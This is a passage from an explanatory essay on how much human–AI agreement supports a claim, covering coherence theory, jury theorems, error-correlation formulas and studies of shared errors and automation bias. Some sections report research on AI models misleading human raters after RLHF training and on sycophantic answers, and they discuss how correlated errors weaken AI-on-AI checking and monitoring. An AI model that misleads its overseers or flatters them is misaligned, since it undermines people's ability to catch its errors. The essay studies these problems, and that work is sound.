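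Some checks still work without an answer key. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic made them less susceptible. The head can have the AI give her the twelve cases again some weeks later, in a different order and with the names removed, and see whether she decides them the same way. Some philosophers also use the public's judgments about particular cases, because they think a philosopher's own judgments have usually been shaped by her principles already. The head could likewise ask parents and pupils about the twelve cases before telling them her rule.

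She can also test the rule on the next case. Suppose a pupil hands his work in late because he spent the weekend at a protest, and tells her that he had an urgent duty to other people. Her rule excuses him. If on reflection she can't accept that, either the rule or her judgment has to change, even though the rule fitted all twelve cases she and the AI used to write it.

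## How much does agreement raise the probability that a claim is true?

When a person and an AI have each examined a claim and accepted it, they resemble two witnesses whose stories match. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered witnesses who are each rather unreliable, and whose individual reports may do little to support a story. But if several of them independently tell the same story, Lewis thought, it becomes highly probable, because false witnesses could tell any of a vast number of stories and two would hardly ever tell the same one. He compared their agreement to drawing the one white marble from a huge lot every time.

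### What the witnesses need

Lewis required that the witnesses not have consulted each other, since unreliable witnesses could otherwise make their stories agree, and that each report have at least some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour rejected the second condition in 1985. He thought that if the witnesses were really independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if there had been no reason to believe any of them beforehand.

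Probability theory supports Lewis. Let $A$ be the claim, $\neg A$ its falsehood, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the two witnesses' reports that $A$ is true. If the reports are independent in the right sense, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg A)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds on $A$ before either witness reports. Each of the other two is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often that witness reports $A$ when it is true than when it is false. A witness with no credibility has a ratio of 1, so any number of such witnesses leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose two people guess a three-digit code by drawing lots, and both say 412. The match is unlikely, but it is equally unlikely whether or not 412 is the right code, so it is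 no evidence that 412 is right.

Michael Huemer gave the first proof of this kind in 1997, and Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extended it to witnesses who report different things. The "right sense" of independence is conditional independence, which means that once we fix whether the claim is true, one report doesn't change the probability of the other. Lewis required this only for the case where the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that his weaker condition ironically leaves room for BonJour's view. Suppose two witnesses each report $A$ one time in ten, whether or not it is true. If $A$ is false, their reports are independent, so both report it one time in a hundred. If $A$ is true, whenever one reports it, the other does too, so both report it one time in ten. Either report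 alone is no evidence for $A$, but the two together are ten times as likely if $A$ is true as if it is false.

Huemer later doubted his own proof. In *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007), he derived a condition under which two sources that lack individual credibility can still make a claim more probable by agreeing. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he proposed that a report lacks individual credibility if it leaves the claim's probability unchanged once we know that the other witness did not back it up. But if agreement would raise the probability, such a report already raises it a little before the second witness speaks, since the second witness may yet agree. Olsson would therefore call the report slightly credible, so the dispute is more about what "no credibility" should mean than about the mathematics.

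Olsson also found a mistake in Lewis that matters more in practice. Lewis wrote that nobody needs to know how credible the individual reports are, as long as each has some credibility. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 per cent and ten independent witnesses report it. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability rises to 91 per cent. If each has a ratio of 1.1, it rises to less than 3 per cent. Knowing only that ten witnesses agreed is therefore not enough to work out how probable the claim is.

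A closer fit between the reports doesn't solve this problem. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of how well reports fit together can guarantee that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and equally credible. They constructed two sets of three reports, one of which is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other if they are more reliable. Olsson gives a simpler example. Two people say that a die landed on one. Of a hundred other people, 99 say one and the last says one or two. The hundred reports are much better evidence that the die landed on one, even though only the pair agree perfectly.

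Coherence can still be useful despite these results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Angere in which the more coherent set of claims was usually also the more probable one, on almost every established measure of coherence.

### Condorcet's jury

When judges are independent and fairly competent, the majority of a large group can be right much more often than a single judge. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this in 1785 for groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, he assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with group size (counting only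 odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is nearly always close to 60 per cent, so the majority is nearly always right. Asking an AI the same question a hundred times, or polling a hundred people who have all asked it, doesn't justify the same confidence, because the answers are likely to share errors.

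The independence assumption usually fails, even when the voters never speak to each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still share evidence, concepts or an overheated room, and anything shared that misleads one voter will tend to mislead the rest. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that jurors' votes depend on the evidence presented in court, not directly on whether the defendant is guilty. If a witness lies convincingly, every juror hears the same lie.

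One repair is to assume that voters are independent only once the shared influences are held fixed. But in some cases the shared evidence is misleading, and each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, which breaks Condorcet's other assumption. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this, as long as voters are competent to any given degree at least as often as they are incompetent to that degree. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy cannot exceed the probability that the shared evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way).

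Suppose the evidence is good in 90 per cent of cases and misleading in the other 10 per cent. Each voter is right 80 per cent of the time when the evidence is good and 20 per cent of the time when it is misleading. Overall, a single voter is right 74 per cent of the time, a majority of three about 82 per cent, and a majority of a very large group 90 per cent. In the misleading cases, however, adding voters lowers the chance of a right answer, from 20 per cent for one voter to about 10 per cent for a majority of three.

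In another model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 80 per cent of the time when judging alone. When the leader is wrong, another voter is right only if they judge for themselves and judge correctly. If the probability of copying is below 37.5 per cent, that happens more than half the time, and a large enough group will outvote a mistaken leader. Above 37.5 per cent, a large group is almost always wrong when the leader is, so a million voters are no more reliable than one. A popular AI could easily become an opinion leader for people who consult it before they vote.

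### How often both accept a false claim

When a person and an AI are the only two judges, they have no majority to appeal to. The rate that matters most is false agreement, which is how often both accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a formula for this rate to study language models that audit each other, but the formula holds for any two judges.

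Suppose an editor has 2,000 statements that readers sent in for a book of local facts. Half are true, but she doesn't know which. She and an AI judge every statement separately. The AI accepts 100 of the 1,000 false statements and she accepts 200. Each accepts 900 of the 1,000 true ones, including 810 that both accept. If she relied on the AI alone, the book would contain 1,000 statements, 10 per cent of them false.

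How many false statements get past both of them? Consider only the false ones. Let $E_1$ now be 1 when the AI accepts a false statement and 0 when it rejects it, and let $E_2$ be the same for the editor. Their averages are the two error rates, $p_1 = 0.1$ and $p_2 = 0.2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the false-agreement rate, $FA$. The covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or $FA - p_1p_2$. It is also equal to their correlation $\rho$ times their two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Setting the two expressions for the covariance equal and rearranging gives

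$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from a tendency to accept the same false statements. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and $FA$ is $0.1 \times 0.2$, or 2 per cent. The AI and the editor then both accept 810 true statements and 20 false ones, so about 2.4 per cent of the 830 are false. The editor's check has cut the share of false statements by about three quarters, from the AI's original 10 per cent.

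If $\rho$ is 0.4 and the two standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, the second term is $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.4$, or 4.8 per cent, and $FA$ rises to 6.8 per cent. Both parties now accept 68 false statements. If they still both accept 810 true ones, 68 of the 878 statements, or about 7.7 per cent, are false. If their mistakes about true statements were equally correlated, both would accept 846 true ones, and the figure would be 7.4 per cent. Most of the benefit of the second opinion has gone, although neither party has become less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found that positive correlations are common between language models, so independence is better treated as the best case than as the default.

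The false-agreement rate $FA$ also can't exceed the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$, because the two parties can't both accept more false statements than the more accurate of them accepts alone. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, the error rates are 10 and 5 per cent, and false agreement is 0.5 per cent if the errors are independent but could be as high as 5 per cent. Knowing how accurate both parties are therefore still leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how often they are wrong together.

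In the editor's case the limit is 10 per cent, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of two thirds. Both would then accept 100 false statements and 810 true ones, so 11 per cent of the jointly accepted statements would be false, compared with 10 per cent for the AI alone. The editor would have caught none of the AI's errors and rejected 90 of the true statements it had accepted. With these numbers, her check increases the share of accepted statements that are false once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.58.

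How often the editor and the AI agree is a poor guide to how much their agreement raises the probability that a claim is true. They give the same verdict on 78 per cent of the 2,000 statements when their errors are independent and on 83 per cent when $\rho$ is 0.4, although their agreement is less trustworthy in the second case. Frequent agreement also does not prove that the errors are dependent. Even with independent errors, the editor accepts 55 per cent of all the statements but 83 per cent of those the AI accepts, because both are fairly good at recognising true statements.

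If the editor copies the AI's verdicts, she accepts the same 900 true and 100 false statements, so the share of false ones returns to 10 per cent and her agreement adds no evidence. Zach Barnett (not the philosopher who invented Raymond and his island) argues more generally that if someone could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone.

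Alvin Goldman defended a similar principle about followers who repeat whatever a guru says, but *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that it is not true in general. There is at least one plausible kind of exception. If the editor had tested five AIs on statements she could look up and copied the one that did best, her copying it would be some evidence for its verdicts. But that evidence would come from her earlier tests, and copying the next thousand verdicts would add nothing to it.

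### When there are many ways to be wrong

The editor and the AI only said yes or no. Lewis's witnesses could have told countless different stories, and agreement on one of many possible answers can be much stronger evidence. Suppose two people answer a question with one right answer and $m$ wrong ones. Each is right with probability $q$, their errors are independent, and a person who is wrong is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. They are both right with probability $q^2$, and they give the same wrong answer with probability $(1-q)^2/m$. So the probability that an answer they share is right is

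$$\frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2/m}$$

If the human and the AI are each right half the time, their agreement on a yes-or-no question, where $m$ is 1, leaves the probability at 50 per cent. With nine possible wrong answers it is 90 per cent, and with 99 it is 99 per cent. Being right half the time is no better than guessing when there are two options, but far better than guessing when there are a hundred. If both guessed among the hundred, their agreement would leave the probability at 1 per cent, as Lewis's second condition requires.

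If a statement gives the year the town hall burned down, the editor can ask the AI for the year without showing it the statement. If the AI's answer matches the one she reached independently, that is much better evidence than if both had only judged that the printed year looks right, since a wrong year can look right to both of them.

Wrong answers often cluster, but the formula assumes they are spread evenly. For example, many people who don't know the capital of Australia say Sydney. Suppose a quiz question offers ten cities, and each player is right half the time, but four fifths of the wrong answers are "Sydney" and the rest are spread evenly over the other eight cities. The probability that an answer shared by two players is right is then about 61 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if all the wrong answers were spread evenly. The players' errors are still independent given the right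 answer, so independence alone doesn't guarantee that agreement is strong evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of language models also choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict.

### When most of the claims are false

Half of the editor's statements were true. People also ask for checks on material in which a much smaller share of the statements is true, for instance when they have an AI list every conceivable cause of a fault and then look for the real one. The table shows what share of the accepted claims would be false at the same error rates.

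| Claims that are false to begin with | False among those the AI accepts | False among those both accept, independent errors | False among those both accept, $\rho$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% | 71% | 89% |

In the bottom row, with independent errors, agreement raises the probability that a claim is true from 1 per cent to 29 per cent. This large increase may be enough to decide which claims to investigate first, but most claims that pass both checks are still false. Even if both parties were as careful as they were with the book of local facts, someone who relied on their joint record there would now trust them far too much.

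Olsson discusses a case in which four equally reliable witnesses explain why a dog died. Two of them independently say it was witchcraft. Of the others, one says it was cancer and the other says it was pneumonia, though both illnesses could have contributed. Even though the first two agree completely, it is more probable that the dog had both illnesses than that anyone bewitched it, because witchcraft was so improbable to start with.

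An odd story sometimes gains more from agreement than an ordinary one. In *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann discuss reports that seem "too odd not to be true". Suppose a cat goes missing, and two neighbours who haven't spoken to each other both say it is in the organ loft of the church. Before their reports, the probability that the cat was there was one in a thousand. If the cat is there, each neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of saying so. If it isn't, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the organ loft. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 500, and together they raise the probability that the cat is there to 99.6 per cent.

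If both had said "the garden shed", their agreement would have been much weaker evidence. Suppose the shed had a 10 per cent chance beforehand, and a quarter of the neighbours would name it even when the cat was elsewhere, because people expect cats to be there. Each report would then be only twice as likely if the cat was in the shed as if it was not, and the two together would raise the shed's probability to 31 per cent. Agreement can therefore make an improbable claim likely if hardly anyone would assert it by mistake. It is weaker support for a popular myth, because a person and an AI may both have read the myth many times and can repeat it without any evidence that it is true.

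### What a disagreement shows

The editor learns from a disagreement that someone is wrong, but not who. The same was true of the officer who compared her verdicts on 50 old reports with the AI's. If a question has more than two possible answers, both may be wrong, as when one says Australia's capital is Sydney and the other says Melbourne.

If their errors are independent, the AI accepts and the editor rejects 170 of the 2,000 statements, of which 90 are true and 80 false, so siding with either is little better than tossing a coin. The editor accepts and the AI rejects another 270, of which 90 are true and 180 false, so the AI is right twice as often as she is. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the first group shrinks to 122 statements, 90 of them true, and she would do well to side with the AI there too. How she should respond to the same pair of verdicts therefore depends on how their errors are related,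 which she can't learn from the verdicts alone. How far she should defer to the more accurate party also depends partly on what else she knows about the statement.

Disagreements still help her decide which statements to check. If their errors are independent, she and the AI disagree on 440 statements, and one of them is wrong about each. They agree on the other 1,560 and are both wrong about only 30 of those, having accepted 20 false statements and rejected 10 true ones. If she looks up all 440 in the town archive, only those 30 mistakes remain. With a $\rho$ of 0.4, she has only 344 statements to look up, but 78 mistakes remain among the statements they agreed on.

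## Do people and AI make the same mistakes?

The editor's error correlation was invented. To measure a real one, researchers have to give people and an AI the same questions, keep their answers separate, and mark both against an answer key. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an order. Others were puzzles or factual questions. Three people answered each question without AI help, three answered it with one kind of AI help, and three with another. Shi and colleagues took the most common of the three answers as the people's answer.

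### When they work apart

People working alone got 62.5 per cent of the questions right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main AI model in the comparison, got 65.3 per cent, but they often missed different questions. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5 per cent. Both were wrong on 22 per cent, well above the 13 per cent expected if their errors were independent ($0.375 \times 0.347$). Still, the people were right on more than a third of the questions Sonnet missed. Anyone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have scored 78 per cent.

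Some of the differences follow a pattern. On one group of household tasks, people refused 48 dangerous orders that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also raised more false alarms about deception. Among reports of insider trading, it flagged 31 honest ones that people cleared, while people flagged only two that it cleared. But Sonnet did better on 58 questions about fairness, drawn from legislation and medical sources, scoring 84.5 per cent to people's 38 per cent. Someone who knows about such patterns can correct for them, like the user who knew that ChatGPT mistranslated "defeat" and could correct the word.

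These figures won't hold for every task. Shi and colleagues wanted questions on which both people and models make mistakes, so they kept only datasets on which a model scored below 70 per cent in a trial run. They dropped a test about finding hidden backdoors in programs because the model got 95.8 per cent right. On a test like that, people could correct at most about 4 per cent of the answers, however different their errors were from the model's.

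A lone checker would also do worse than the groups of three. On questions about cultural knowledge, one person was right 60 per cent of the time on average, and a group of three 71 per cent. No one knows how many of the unassisted people looked things up online, perhaps with an AI's help. If many did, the results would overstate how closely people's own errors resemble an AI's.

### When the AI helps

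In the first kind of help, Sonnet supplied its three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and the person chose the final answer. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was most confident about. The person could edit those answers and had to answer the remaining questions.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 per cent for people alone to 61.7 per cent with the first kind of help and 64.5 per cent with the second. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with the first kind of help. On the questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with the second. On the questions the models got right, it rose by 7.3 points with the first kind of help and 11.5 points with the second.

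With Sonnet's help, the two changes nearly cancel. A gain of 7.3 points on 65.3 per cent of the questions adds 4.8 points to the overall score, and a loss of 16.1 points on the other 34.7 per cent subtracts 5.6. The table shows how this affects the overlap between people's final answers and the answers Sonnet gave alone.

| Share of all questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|
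| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

These shares imply that the error correlation rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6, and Gemini's help had a similar effect. On the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, the correlation was 0.41 between unassisted people and the models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People who had help were therefore about as likely to share an AI's errors as another AI was, which average scores alone would not show.

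One question shows how Gemini's help can mislead raters. A user asks whether any studies have found that music has bad effects on hormones, and the rater has to pick the better of two replies. Both make the same four points, but one ends by asking whether they resemble what the user saw in a film. The person who had the original conversation preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. Three raters saw a version of the question with Gemini's answers filled in. Gemini judged the film reference irrelevant because the user had not mentioned a film, and rated the other reply better. This led all three to choose the other reply. Gemini's reasoning was sensible as far as it went, but the film had probably come up earlier in the conversation, which the raters could not see.

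Another approach is to collect the two answers separately and then choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing that relied mostly on the person's and the AI's confidence, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Confidence did not predict well enough who was right. On 39 of the dangerous household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on consistency kept the wrong answer.

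The comparison between people with and without help is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Still, less able people would probably have done worse on all the questions, whereas the people with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right. That pattern is hard to explain unless they were following the model.

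### Asking a second AI

Someone who disagrees with an AI may ask another AI to settle the matter. Of the test questions that Sonnet got wrong, Gemini answered about 24 per cent correctly, while people working alone answered about 37 per cent correctly. Gemini and the people were almost equally accurate overall, so Gemini was the worse check on Sonnet only because it tended to miss the same questions as Sonnet.

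Suppose the editor and an AI disagree about whether a statement is true, and she thinks they are equally likely to be right. She asks a second AI without telling it either answer. Both AIs are right 80 per cent of the time, and their error correlation is 0.6. When the first AI is right, the second agrees with it 92 per cent of the time, and when the first is wrong, the second makes the same mistake 68 per cent of the time. If the second AI agrees with the first, the odds that the first is right go up by a factor of only $0.92/0.68$, or about 1.35. Ignoring any errors the editor shares with the second AI, the probability that the first AI is right rises from 50 to 57.5 per cent. If the two AIs' errors were independent, it would rise to 80 per cent.

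If the second AI sides with the editor instead, the probability that she is right rises to 80 per cent, the same as if the errors were independent. She should therefore give very little weight to a second AI's agreement with the first, but a good deal to its agreement with her, provided that it isn't just being sycophantic.

Pairs of models from different companies share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Part of the excess may come from tempting options that would also attract people, such as Sydney in a question about Australia's capital.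 But when both models were wrong, more accurate pairs chose the same wrong option more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. Two of the best models from rival companies may therefore be poor checks on each other.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A person who is right about something that both the judge and the model being judged get wrong will lose marks in the same way.

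Adding more AIs soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. If $k$ judges are about equally accurate and equally correlated, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones, where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. For this panel that comes to 2.18. A panel of a thousand such judges would still be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones, since the formula can't exceed $1/\bar{\phi}$. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

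Choosing the second AI from a different model family does little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With the second, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so testing a particular pair on questions like one's own is better than choosing models by developer.

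The correlations also vary widely across these studies because the questions and models differ. The 0.41 correlation between people and AI is therefore useful mainly in comparison with the 0.60 correlation between two AIs on the same questions, and is a poor guide to what other questions or models would show.

### Catching shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements need an answer key, which the editor doesn't have for new statements. Gorbett and colleagues show that contradictions can reveal some shared errors without one. They use pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A judge that accepts both has accepted a false statement. If two judges each accept both, they have accepted the same false statement, even if nobody knows which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the rate of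 false agreement.

Suppose two judges go through 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement, so the test reveals those errors. In the other four, both reject the true statement. They have accepted one statement and rejected the other, just as they would have if they were right, so the verdicts alone can't reveal these four errors.

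How much the test misses depends on the judges. Many models tend to answer yes to everything, which makes their errors easy to detect. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the test detected 30 to 78 per cent of the models' shared errors on three datasets. On these datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of what both models accepted was false, but the test alone could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false. The test does worst with judges trained to answer such pairs consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

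The editor could try the test on herself and the AI. On Monday they each judge whether the town hall burned down before 1900, and a week later whether it burned down in 1900 or after. If both accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. But suppose she and the AI both learned from the same unreliable local history that the fire was in 1887, when it was in 1907. They will accept the first statement and reject the second every time. The test is good at revealing carelessness and a habit of saying yes, but it can't reveal a false belief that both hold consistently.

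### What people pass on to AI

Language models learn from what people have written, including their misconceptions. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists the repetition of widespread falsehoods as a known kind of model error. Even when nobody has written down a particular wrong answer, an AI can reach it in a way similar to how people do.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes to complete. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, which 79 per cent of the people gave. When the scene had a stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent gave that answer, perhaps because they pictured the stew on the stove. Changes of this kind affected models in similar ways. Across the types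 of scene, the accuracy of one fairly small model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with people's at 0.89. When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the parts of this model that responded most to the particular objects in a scene, its answers became much less like people's. Switching off the parts that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of", had far less effect.

The most accurate models matched the pattern of people's answers less closely. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the people. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) finds that models made human-like kinds of error on its reasoning tasks, but order effects were weaker and less consistent than in people. If better models share fewer errors with people and more with one another, it will become harder to replace a person's check with a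 second AI's, although the person will also have fewer errors to find.

People also write many of the answer keys that developers use to train and test models. If a key contains a common mistake, a model trained on it learns the mistake. A test based on the same key then marks both the model and the people who share the mistake as correct, so the measured error rates don't include their shared mistake.

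A faulty answer key can also make judges appear to share errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in a key to yes-or-no questions are wrong. Two judges who never made a mistake would each score 95 per cent, and their apparent errors would be perfectly correlated. Shi and colleagues required only that labels be at least 90 per cent accurate, so some of the 22 per cent of questions that both people and Sonnet "got wrong" may be mislabelled. Faulty keys can't fully explain the errors that models share with each other, because Gorbett and colleagues found error correlations of roughly 0.3 even on simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

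A third source of shared errors is training on human approval. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the main model so that its answers score well. This could make the model's errors overlap more with people's even while it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which people would notice 60. If training removes 50 of those 60 and none of the others, the model makes half as many errors. But people would notice only 10 of the remaining 50, so the share they catch falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

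Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on human approval, or on automatic stand-ins for it, and then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers. On questions about long passages, that share rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one experiment and from 47 to 70 per cent in another. For computer programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

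In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in the original training setup that made it unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claim. They didn't rerun the other two, but these figures are now weak evidence.

There is also less evidence than one might expect that people's approval teaches models to agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three collections of human preferences, the answers people preferred were only slightly more agreeable on average. In one of the three, people often preferred the less agreeable answer. Developers also use AI models instead of people to rate answers, which may encourage agreement more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that AI raters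 favoured sycophantic answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

### What people pick up from AI

People can also acquire an AI's errors by working with it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. AI systems tended to amplify the biases in human judgments, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased themselves, often without realising it. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between people, partly because of how people regarded the AI.

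*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it, although the mistakes were noticeable and the task was easy enough to do well without help. The newer research found that warning people about AI error reduced this effect.

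An AI can also push people away from a bias they already had. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, four groups of people began with a tendency to make stereotyped choices about men and women. Each group's choices then shifted with the bias built into the simulated AI it used, strengthening the stereotype in some cases and reversing it in others. Such a reversal may be welcome, but it still makes people's judgment less independent of the AI's.

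An error correlation measured when someone first starts using an AI may therefore be too low a year later. If the editor writes down her own verdict before she looks at the AI's, the AI's verdict can't influence hers on that statement, but she may still repeat a mistake she picked up from the AI months ago. The unassisted people in the study by Shi and colleagues may also have repeated mistakes they picked up from AI, since they came from a pool of workers who do AI-related tasks.

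## How well do people catch AI errors?

The editor would catch 80 per cent of the false statements that the AI accepted for the book of local facts if her errors and the AI's were independent, but this catch rate would be only 32 per cent if $\rho$ were 0.4. Both figures assume that she judges each statement before she sees the AI's verdict. Most people who check an AI start from its finished answer, and in the study by Shi and colleagues, people caught far fewer of the models' errors after seeing the models' suggestions.

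The share of AI errors that people catch means little on its own, since an editor who rejected everything would catch every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of error-catching must also measure how often people leave correct output unchanged.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the officer would have done if she had changed 30 per cent to 43. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as she would have done if the AI had found no fault with her draft and she had stopped looking.

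### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some people could consult an AI. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that are largely missing from text online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time.

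In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Among people who were not paid for accuracy, those without the AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and those with it got 9.2 per cent. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

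If people had used the AI only for questions they would otherwise have left blank, they would have got at least as many right as those without it. Some of them must have given up a right answer that they had or would have reached by themselves.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, half the people earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With the AI available, payment raised the share of right answers from 10 to 17 per cent in one experiment and from 11 to 16 per cent in the next. In the third, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone having to ask, the share rose from 7 to 14 per cent. But paid people with the AI declined at most 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 21 to 41 per cent for paid people without it.

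Under this payment rule, it makes sense to answer only if you are more than 50 per cent sure. In the first of the three experiments, paid people who had the AI answered 17 per cent of the questions correctly and declined to answer 2 per cent. At that rate they would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for paid people without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and an AI that usually gets film questions right is worth asking. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Like a visitor to Henry's town who takes a papier-mâché barn for a real one, someone who trusted Step 3.5 Flash's answers was mistaken but perhaps not unreasonable. The loss of right answers is harder to excuse. Nobody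 has yet tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

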